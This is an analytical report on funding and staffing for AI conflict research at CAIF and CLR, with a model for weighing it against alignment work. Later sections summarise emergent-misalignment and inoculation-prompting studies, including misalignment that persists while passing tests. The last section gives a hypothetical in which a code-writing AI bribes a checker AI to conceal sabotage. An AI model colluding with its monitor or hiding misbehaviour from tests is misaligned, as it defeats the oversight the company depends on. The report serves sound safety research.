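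CAIF's selection criteria may also encourage some conflict research and discourage other work. In its 2025 call, CAIF lists research on avoiding the most severe conflicts involving AI as an example of what it wants, but it warns that theory with very restrictive assumptions is unlikely to be relevant to advanced AI. Someone working on safe Pareto improvements could reasonably wonder whether a proof about programs that read each other's code would qualify. The warning is sensible, since those assumptions are the main weakness of the theory, but it might discourage the people trying to remove them.

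### What happened in later rounds

For 2025, CAIF listed specific research areas, asked for two-page proposals first, and gave shortlisted applicants the reviewers' comments. It also created a track for early-career researchers, with grants of up to £100,000. It planned to put about 40% less effort into the early stages so that staff could help the most promising applicants, accepting that it would reject a few good ideas by mistake.

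By late July 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) had made at least five grants that year, one to Uppsala through the new track and four that it hadn't yet published. That is already more than the three it made from over 350 applications in 2024. The supply of good researchers can't have changed much in seven months, so the increase suggests that the old process was part of the reason it had made so few grants. This is only moderate evidence, because CAIF didn't say how many people had applied or how much the unpublished grants were worth.

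The grants on catastrophic conflict were small. Those for CLR's study of spite, Uppsala's work on coercion and SIPRI's study of international security totalled about £150,000 at rough exchange rates, about the size of one typical CAIF grant. CAIF found narrow projects to fund after it changed its process, but it hasn't shown that the field could use several million pounds a year.

The fellowship figures suggest a shortage of senior people. CAIF judged 30% of the 150 first-round applications relevant and high-quality, which is 45 people for 16 places. It describes the 240 second-round applications as a 35% increase, but the rise from 150 is 60%, so the two totals may not have been counted the same way. Interest grew by either figure, while the number of places fell to 14. If 30% of the second-round applications were also strong, 72 strong applicants competed for those places.

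Extra money could plausibly pay for more of these students. But only one of the 14 new fellows mentions avoiding catastrophic conflict in their profile, so more fellowships of this kind would mostly expand the middle field. Students also need supervisors, and new students take years to become supervisors themselves. Shorter programmes may help. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes one in Cape Town, for which the foundation provided both money and research oversight.

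### CAIF's reserves

The Cooperative AI Foundation held £2,720,897 in reserves at the end of 2024, after subtracting what it owed. That was about 18 times the minimum its policy requires, which is about £150,000, or three months of general operating costs. Reserves grew by £636,290 that year, about as much as the foundation left unspent in its grant budget.

The multiple of 18 exaggerates the surplus because the minimum doesn't allow for grants. CAIF spent an average of about £2.04m a year in 2023 and 2024, and at that rate the reserves would last about 16 months. CAIF depends so heavily on one donor that it has good reason to keep that much, and it made finding a wider range of donors part of its new chief executive's job. Even so, a lack of money clearly didn't limit its grants in 2024. A donor considering CAIF now should ask how much of the reserves it has since committed and which projects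 it would fund next.

### CLR's staff and its appeal

CLR has had more trouble with staffing than CAIF. Clifton and Taylor have left, and Tristan Cook is now managing director, while Niels Warncke leads the empirical research. CLR also cut its community building back to essentials because of staff departures in 2024 and 2025.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) intended to hire three researchers in 2025, according to its *2025 Plans*. The later review names one, who came from the summer fellowship. The fellowship attracted a record number of applications, but CLR took only four people so that it could mentor them properly. Again, there were many junior candidates but too few experienced people to supervise them, though CLR may also have hired cautiously while its leadership was changing.

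The plans also give some evidence about tractability. CLR was choosing among three subjects for its main experimental work: personas, AI assistants for strategy research, and how models behave in long interactions with one another, including negotiations. It intended to decide based on tractability, fit with its team, and opportunities to work with others. It chose personas, which is a mildly bad sign for research on negotiation. The sign is only mild because CLR did not explain why it turned the other subjects down, and team fit or a lack of opportunities to work with others could have ruled out negotiation even if the problem was tractable.

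The Center on Long-Term Risk sought $400,000 for 2026, or about £315,000, which is less than a quarter of its normal spending. The money was meant to pay for three to five new posts and more computing, while keeping a year's reserves. At £70,000 each, the posts would cost £210,000 to £350,000 a year, so the request looks realistic.

Most of the money wouldn't go to conflict research, however. If the strategic readiness researcher and the community coordinator both divided their time equally between bargaining and personas, conflict research would get the equivalent of one post out of three to five, or roughly £60,000 to £105,000 of the appeal. A donor who cares only about conflict would do better to ask whether CLR could hire someone to work on safe Pareto improvements, and who would supervise them.

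Together with CAIF's three narrow grants, this comes to between £210,000 and £260,000, or about a sixth to a fifth of the narrow field's annual spending. The field could probably use somewhat more, because this total leaves out CAIF's unpublished grants and good proposals that nobody funded. A funder offering another £250,000 might reasonably hope to see it used within a year or so. To spend £5m, the funder would first have to find people able to lead new groups, and until then $e$ would be close to zero for most of the money.

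## Testing whether conflict work takes people and money from alignment

New conflict research groups need leaders and money, and some of both could have gone to alignment. Money is probably the smaller worry, because the main funder of conflict research doesn't list alignment among its priorities. The effect on hiring is harder to judge. A scholar of war who starts to study AI takes almost nothing away from alignment, but the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now recruits people whom an alignment group might well have hired.

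### The test

Let $v$ be the value of a year's work by a conflict researcher, measured in years of work by an alignment researcher. Let $f$ be the displacement share (called *s* when it first came up, but $S$ now stands for importance). An extra year of conflict research is worth $v$ and costs alignment $f$, so it does good overall when

$$v > f$$

The value of $v$ comes from the break-even calculation for neglect. It was 2 in the example where importance times tractability was 1/10 and the fields had 30 and 600 people. Since $f$ can't exceed 1, displacement can't outweigh the value of conflict work in that example. The test matters to people who put $v$ below 1, meaning that they would prefer an extra alignment researcher to an extra conflict researcher.

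Suppose $v$ is 0.5 and a donor gives £700,000 to conflict research, enough for ten years of work at £70,000 a year. The donor would otherwise have given a fifth of the money to alignment, so $f$ is 0.2. If salaries are the same in both fields, alignment loses two years of work. The conflict research is worth five years of alignment work, so the net gain is three years. Now suppose a researcher plans to spend ten years on conflict and would otherwise have had an 80% chance of working on alignment. Alignment loses eight years of work on average and the conflict research is again worth five, so the net loss is three years.

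Conflict research may also help alignment along the way. If each year of it gives alignment the equivalent of $b$ extra years, the condition becomes

$$v + b > f$$

If $b$ is 0.4, the researcher's net loss of three years becomes a net gain of one year. But $b$ could be negative if conflict research makes AI systems harder to supervise.

Estimating $f$ from people's career plans tends to overstate it, because an alignment group that loses a candidate can hire someone else. If the replacement comes from outside the field and is 70% as productive, alignment loses only 30% of a researcher's output, and an $f$ of 0.8 falls to 0.24. Many people seem to be waiting for a chance to do alignment research, judging by how many applied to the UK's Alignment Project, but experienced researchers are much harder to replace.

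A year of alignment research takes both a salary and a researcher, so only the loss of the scarcer one matters. Grants for AI safety are growing very quickly, which suggests that researchers are now scarcer than money. A donor who would never have funded alignment can therefore still reduce the amount of alignment research by hiring one of the field's best researchers. That donor should use the $f$ of the person who will fill the post.

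### Where the money would have gone

The Center on Long-Term Risk names four institutional donors: Macroscopic Ventures, Coefficient Giving (under its old name, Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland.

Macroscopic has the strongest interest in conflict. According to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, it aims to reduce existential risks from conflict and from the misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and to improve the welfare of AI systems. *Macroscopic Ventures* on Idealist, a site for nonprofits, also lists AI governance and animal welfare. Neither source lists alignment. In 2021, under its original name, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, it committed $3 million to help set up Vincent Conitzer's lab at Carnegie Mellon (EA Forum, *Polaris Ventures*).

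Macroscopic's motives seem close to CLR's concern with s-risks. Some of CLR's staff advise Macroscopic on grants, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship 2025*, and the Cooperative AI Foundation lists Jesse Clifton, CLR's former director, as a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic. These ties make it less likely that the money would otherwise have gone to alignment. They also mean Macroscopic's support isn't an independent endorsement of CLR's work.

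An $f$ of about 0.1 seems fair for Macroscopic. It shouldn't be zero, because Macroscopic invested in two of Anthropic's early funding rounds, and some of that money presumably paid for alignment research. The test leaves out the value of anything else the money would have funded. Someone who cares about animals would have to count the animal welfare grants that Macroscopic might have made instead.

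The other two large funders, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, seem by contrast to worry about catastrophic risks from AI in general, not especially about s-risks. Coefficient Giving is the biggest private funder of technical AI safety, and Open Philanthropy's grants included $1,557,000 for the running costs of Timaeus, a technical safety group. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives mostly to projects on AI risk, and its 2023 list included one on coordinating alignment work. If CLR hadn't received their money, alignment groups would have been obvious candidates for it, so 0.7 is a reasonable guess for both.

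CLR doesn't say how much each donor gives, so only a rough average is possible. If Macroscopic provided 60% of CLR's income and donors with an $f$ of 0.7 provided the rest, the average would be 0.34. It would be 0.16 if Macroscopic provided 90%, and 0.52 if Macroscopic provided 30%. CAIF gets most of its income from Macroscopic, so its average should be close to 0.1.

CAIF's $10m call for multi-agent safety research draws on other donors, some of which already funded safety work. Granted AI, a grants website, lists Google and Schmidt Sciences among the backers of the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, and Schmidt Sciences also backs the Alignment Project. Schmidt Sciences' share of the call could have gone to larger alignment grants instead, even if its spending on AI safety doubles in 2026, as Manifund expects.

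The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement doesn't give each partner's contribution or the budget it came from. If Google DeepMind and Schmidt Sciences each have an $f$ of 0.5, ARIA and Google.org each have 0.2, and all four contribute equally, the average is 0.35. These are all guesses, and anything from 0.1 to 0.7 would be defensible.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) expects market forces to solve some multi-agent problems and wants its funding call to cover those that companies will neglect. In its guidance for applicants, CAIF also says it avoids work that would probably happen soon without its help. This is a good policy, but a project that nobody else would have done can still use money that alignment would have received.

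### Where the people would have gone

Grant records are the most direct evidence about individuals. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* page lists 46 grants, occasionally with a note on what the recipient would have done otherwise. Nisan Stiennon received $81,000 to spend a year studying what it means for agents to cooperate, instead of working in industry. Anthony DiGiovanni's first grant replaced a teaching job that would have taken about 15 hours a week. He went on to develop much of the later theory of safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). Nathaniel Sauerberg, who extended that theory in 2026, received $15,277 to free him from teaching in 2023.

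These grants took no one out of an alignment job, which suggests a very low $f$ for theorists, but 0.4 is probably a better estimate over a whole career. A funder explaining a grant has a reason to say that the grantee would otherwise have done something less valuable, and these alternatives cover only the months the grant paid for. Stiennon already had strong ties to the AI safety community, and a statistician who studies multi-agent learning could easily have ended up in alignment a few years later.

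Some of the fund's money went to training people for alignment work. The fund gave Johannes Treutlein about $145,000 for a master's degree focused on multi-agent learning, and described the grant as an investment in his career in technical AI safety.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship* lists seven past fellows and their next steps. Three joined CLR, where Nicolas Macé worked on SPIs, and Daniel Tan and Niels Warncke study the personas of language models, which counts as alignment in this report. Of the other four, Lewis Hammond continued his doctorate and began working part time for CAIF, Francis Rhys Ward returned to a doctorate in safe and trusted AI, and two received CLR Fund grants for self-study. CLR chose these seven to advertise the programme, and it made 23 offers in 2023 and 2024 alone, so the proportions are weak evidence of what fellows usually do next.

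The Cooperative AI Foundation's (CAIF's) support for early-career researchers also overlaps with alignment. CAIF spent $34,147 to send Jinyeop Song and Zora Che to the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS), which pairs researchers with mentors in alignment, interpretability and governance. CAIF's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* reports that Song measured how much power language-model agents acquire and Che studied how well models judge their own knowledge. Both stayed on for the program's extension. They may well have gone into alignment without CAIF, but neither project is mainly about conflict, so this support took very little from alignment. A third researcher, Aron Vallinder, was on a different fellowship and studied how norms of cooperation develop among language models.

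People also move from cooperative AI into other safety work. Chris Leong spent years building up the AI safety community before he attended the Cooperative AI Summer School, according to the ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*. He later worked on AI advisers that would help people make wiser decisions.

Recruiting people from other disciplines is easiest to justify. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Sophia Hatz, who received its grant for research on coercion, works in Uppsala University's peace research department and leads a group at a centre for nuclear disarmament. She would probably not have worked on alignment without the grant. For people like her, $f$ is perhaps 0.05, so almost any positive value of $v$ passes the test.

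| Source of money or people | Guess for $f$ | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Macroscopic Ventures | 0.1 | funds cooperative AI but doesn't list alignment |
| Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund | 0.7 | fund a lot of AI safety already |
| Partners in the 2026 call | 0.35 | some already fund safety, others are unclear |
| Scholars of war and peace | 0.05 | established careers elsewhere |
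| Bargaining theorists | 0.4 | alternatives include industry, teaching and alignment |
| Experimenters on language models | 0.85 | have the skills that alignment groups want |

The guesses for people don't allow for replacements. They are also much less certain than they look in the table, because neither charity appears to publish which jobs its recruits turned down or a full list of where they went afterwards. CAIF's profiles of its PhD fellows describe their research but not what they would have studied without the fellowship.

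Rejected applicants would provide a better comparison. CLR made 13 offers from 174 fellowship applications in 2023, and 10 from 219 in 2024. It could ask the candidates who narrowly missed out what they are doing now. If half of them work on alignment, $f$ for the successful fellows is probably around 0.5. The survey would take a few days and would be better evidence than arguments about typical careers.

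### What alignment gained from CLR

CLR's best claim to have helped alignment is its work on emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

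CLR deserves only part of the credit. Two of the paper's eight authors, Tan and Warncke, now work there, but CLR hired Tan after its 2025 summer fellowship, several months after the paper came out. CLR also lists two follow-ups of its own. One found the same effect after training on examples of reward hacking, and the other found it after training on data with no misbehaviour.

OpenAI took up the subject within months. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad advice about subjects including health, law and car maintenance, and the models became broadly misaligned every time. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. They compared models before and after training using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features. Among 2.1 million features,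 they found ten that strongly controlled the behaviour. The most important represented a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. Further training on 200 harmless examples also removed the misalignment on their tests.

Inoculation prompting tries to prevent the problem during training. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it with maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learns both habits. But if every training example begins with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model mostly learns to use capitals, and it answers in English when the researchers remove the instruction. They argue that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

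Tan and colleagues used the same technique against emergent misalignment. During training, they told models that they were malicious, evil assistants, and then removed the instruction afterwards. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* later tested the technique on three models with 6.9 billion parameters each, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

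Anthropic has since used inoculation prompting in training its production models, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Use in production is much stronger evidence of adoption than a follow-up paper, and bargaining research has no comparable example so far.

However, alignment researchers would probably have had the technique anyway. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), a group that included Anthropic staff and fellows, published a paper on it at about the same time. According to a forum post about that paper, *Inoculation prompting*, the groups learned of each other too late to merge their projects, so they coordinated the release and used the name that Tan's group had proposed. CLR's contribution was therefore to test the idea on emergent misalignment and perhaps to speed up its adoption a little.

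The remedy also has a serious weakness. Dubiński and colleagues, who include Tan, found that models can pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles their training data. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. It gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22% of its answers were misaligned when it had to write them as Python strings. Some misalignment also remained after training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, so OpenAI's fix with 200 examples may have hidden the problem from the tests without removing it. After inoculation prompting, an instruction similar in form to the one used in training could bring the misalignment back, even if it meant the opposite.

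The weakness was smaller when models trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning, which is closer to what Anthropic does. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also found that inoculated models that had learned to reward hack scored about as well on alignment as models that had never learned to. But *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that the technique rarely taught models to correct a user's false claim. CLR has worked on these problems too. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) showed across seven set-ups that researchers can misread the results of inoculation prompting if their tests differ too much from the training data.

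The value of $b$ can only be guessed. Suppose CLR's papers on these subjects saved alignment researchers 20 years of work, and that other groups would have produced three-quarters of that benefit without CLR. Dividing the remaining five years among a staff of 12 gives a $b$ of about 0.4. That would be enough to offset the loss to alignment from the researcher in the earlier example.

But most of the papers are alignment research, so their benefits aren't really a by-product of research on conflict, and an extra bargaining theorist wouldn't produce them. For CLR as a whole, valuing the two kinds of work separately is clearer. If half its staff study conflict at a $v$ of 0.5 and half do alignment research of average quality, an average year of work at CLR is worth 0.75. That passes the test for the donor with an $f$ of 0.2 and narrowly fails it for the researcher with an $f$ of 0.8. No published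 evidence shows that work on SPIs benefits alignment, so for a donor who pays only for that work, $b$ should start near zero.

Money has also moved toward alignment. Tan and colleagues did their work at CLR with grants from Open Philanthropy, the Foresight Institute and CAIF. If Open Philanthropy's grant would otherwise have gone to an alignment group, it still paid for alignment research. CAIF's grant came from a budget for cooperative AI, so alignment gained that money.

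### Is CLR becoming an alignment group?

But the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) may have helped alignment mainly because it has been turning into an alignment organisation. In 2025, it announced a strategic shift towards experiments on language models. It made relationships with the AI safety community, AI companies and government safety institutes its main focus for the year, and planned for most of its research to be work that outsiders could easily understand and judge.

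The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also changed its recruitment. *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* encourages applications from people who don't know much about s-risks but want to do empirical AI safety research, and it counts time at MATS as relevant experience. The 2025 advertisement listed five universities and Google DeepMind as collaborators. The 2026 one listed Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Truthful AI, where Betley works. CLR still wanted fellows for SPIs, but in a large part of its recruiting it was now competing with alignment groups for the same people.

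If this reading is right, alignment research loses little even with an $f$ of 0.85, because a programmer who leaves an alignment group to study personas at CLR is still doing alignment research. Donors who gave to CLR to prevent wars between AI systems have more reason to worry.

CLR's researchers would reject that description. Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025) argue in *A Case for Model Persona Research* that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both existential risk and s-risk. CLR's *Model Persona Research Agenda* calls malicious personas more relevant to s-risks than other subjects in AI safety, because a sadistic or spiteful system could produce something worse than extinction. Mia Taylor, then at CLR, made the connection with conflict explicit. Her *Measurement Research Agenda* focuses mainly on suffering that AI systems create deliberately during conflicts, and proposes measuring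 the traits that make such conflicts more likely.

This is a good reason for someone worried about s-risks to fund the work, but a weaker reason to count it as conflict research, because most wars in bargaining theory can happen without malice.

Nobody prominent seems to have published a defense of the opposite claim, that alignment can't spare anyone for conflict research. Nguyen and Barnett come closest when they complain that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence. If they are right, each of those few people is very valuable and $v$ is low for anyone who could join them. But their argument applies equally to the hundreds of people who do other kinds of AI safety research, so it gives no special reason to recruit from conflict research, a field of about 15 people.

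### Better cooperation could help AI systems collude

Conflict research could harm alignment even if it took no people or money from it. Suppose one AI system writes a company's software and another checks it for sabotage. The checker gets a payoff of 1 for each act of sabotage it reports. The writer gets 5 if its sabotage goes through and 0 if the checker reports it. If the writer gives the checker 2 to stay silent, the writer keeps 3, and both systems are better off than if the checker had reported the sabotage.

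The two systems may fail to make this deal because the writer can't commit to keeping its side of the bargain. Research on credible commitments between AI systems could remove that obstacle. The deal also counts as a Pareto improvement, because the definition covers only the parties to the bargain and the company isn't one of them. The deal is the kind of collusion that Hammond and colleagues warn about.

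The Cooperative AI Foundation accepts that some of the skills it promotes could also help AI systems deceive or threaten others. It therefore favours "differential progress", meaning research that improves skills which raise social welfare in many situations more than it improves skills that are also useful for harm. This policy would catch the deal between the writer and the checker only if social welfare includes the company's welfare. Researchers often measure only the payoffs of the agents in the experiment, and by that measure the deal looks like a success.

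The danger varies a lot between projects. Making a model less spiteful, or giving it a surrogate goal so that threats do less damage, does little to help systems collude. Programs that read each other's code and make binding promises help much more. For work on such programs, $b$ might be −0.2, and a donor with an $f$ of 0.2 would then need a $v$ above 0.4.

Researchers could measure this with existing methods. They could put the models that Piche and colleagues trained to cooperate in the coin game into the checker's position and count how often they accept the bribe. If the models accepted it more often after this training than before it, $b$ would be negative for that training method, and developers would have a reason not to use it on any system that supervises another.
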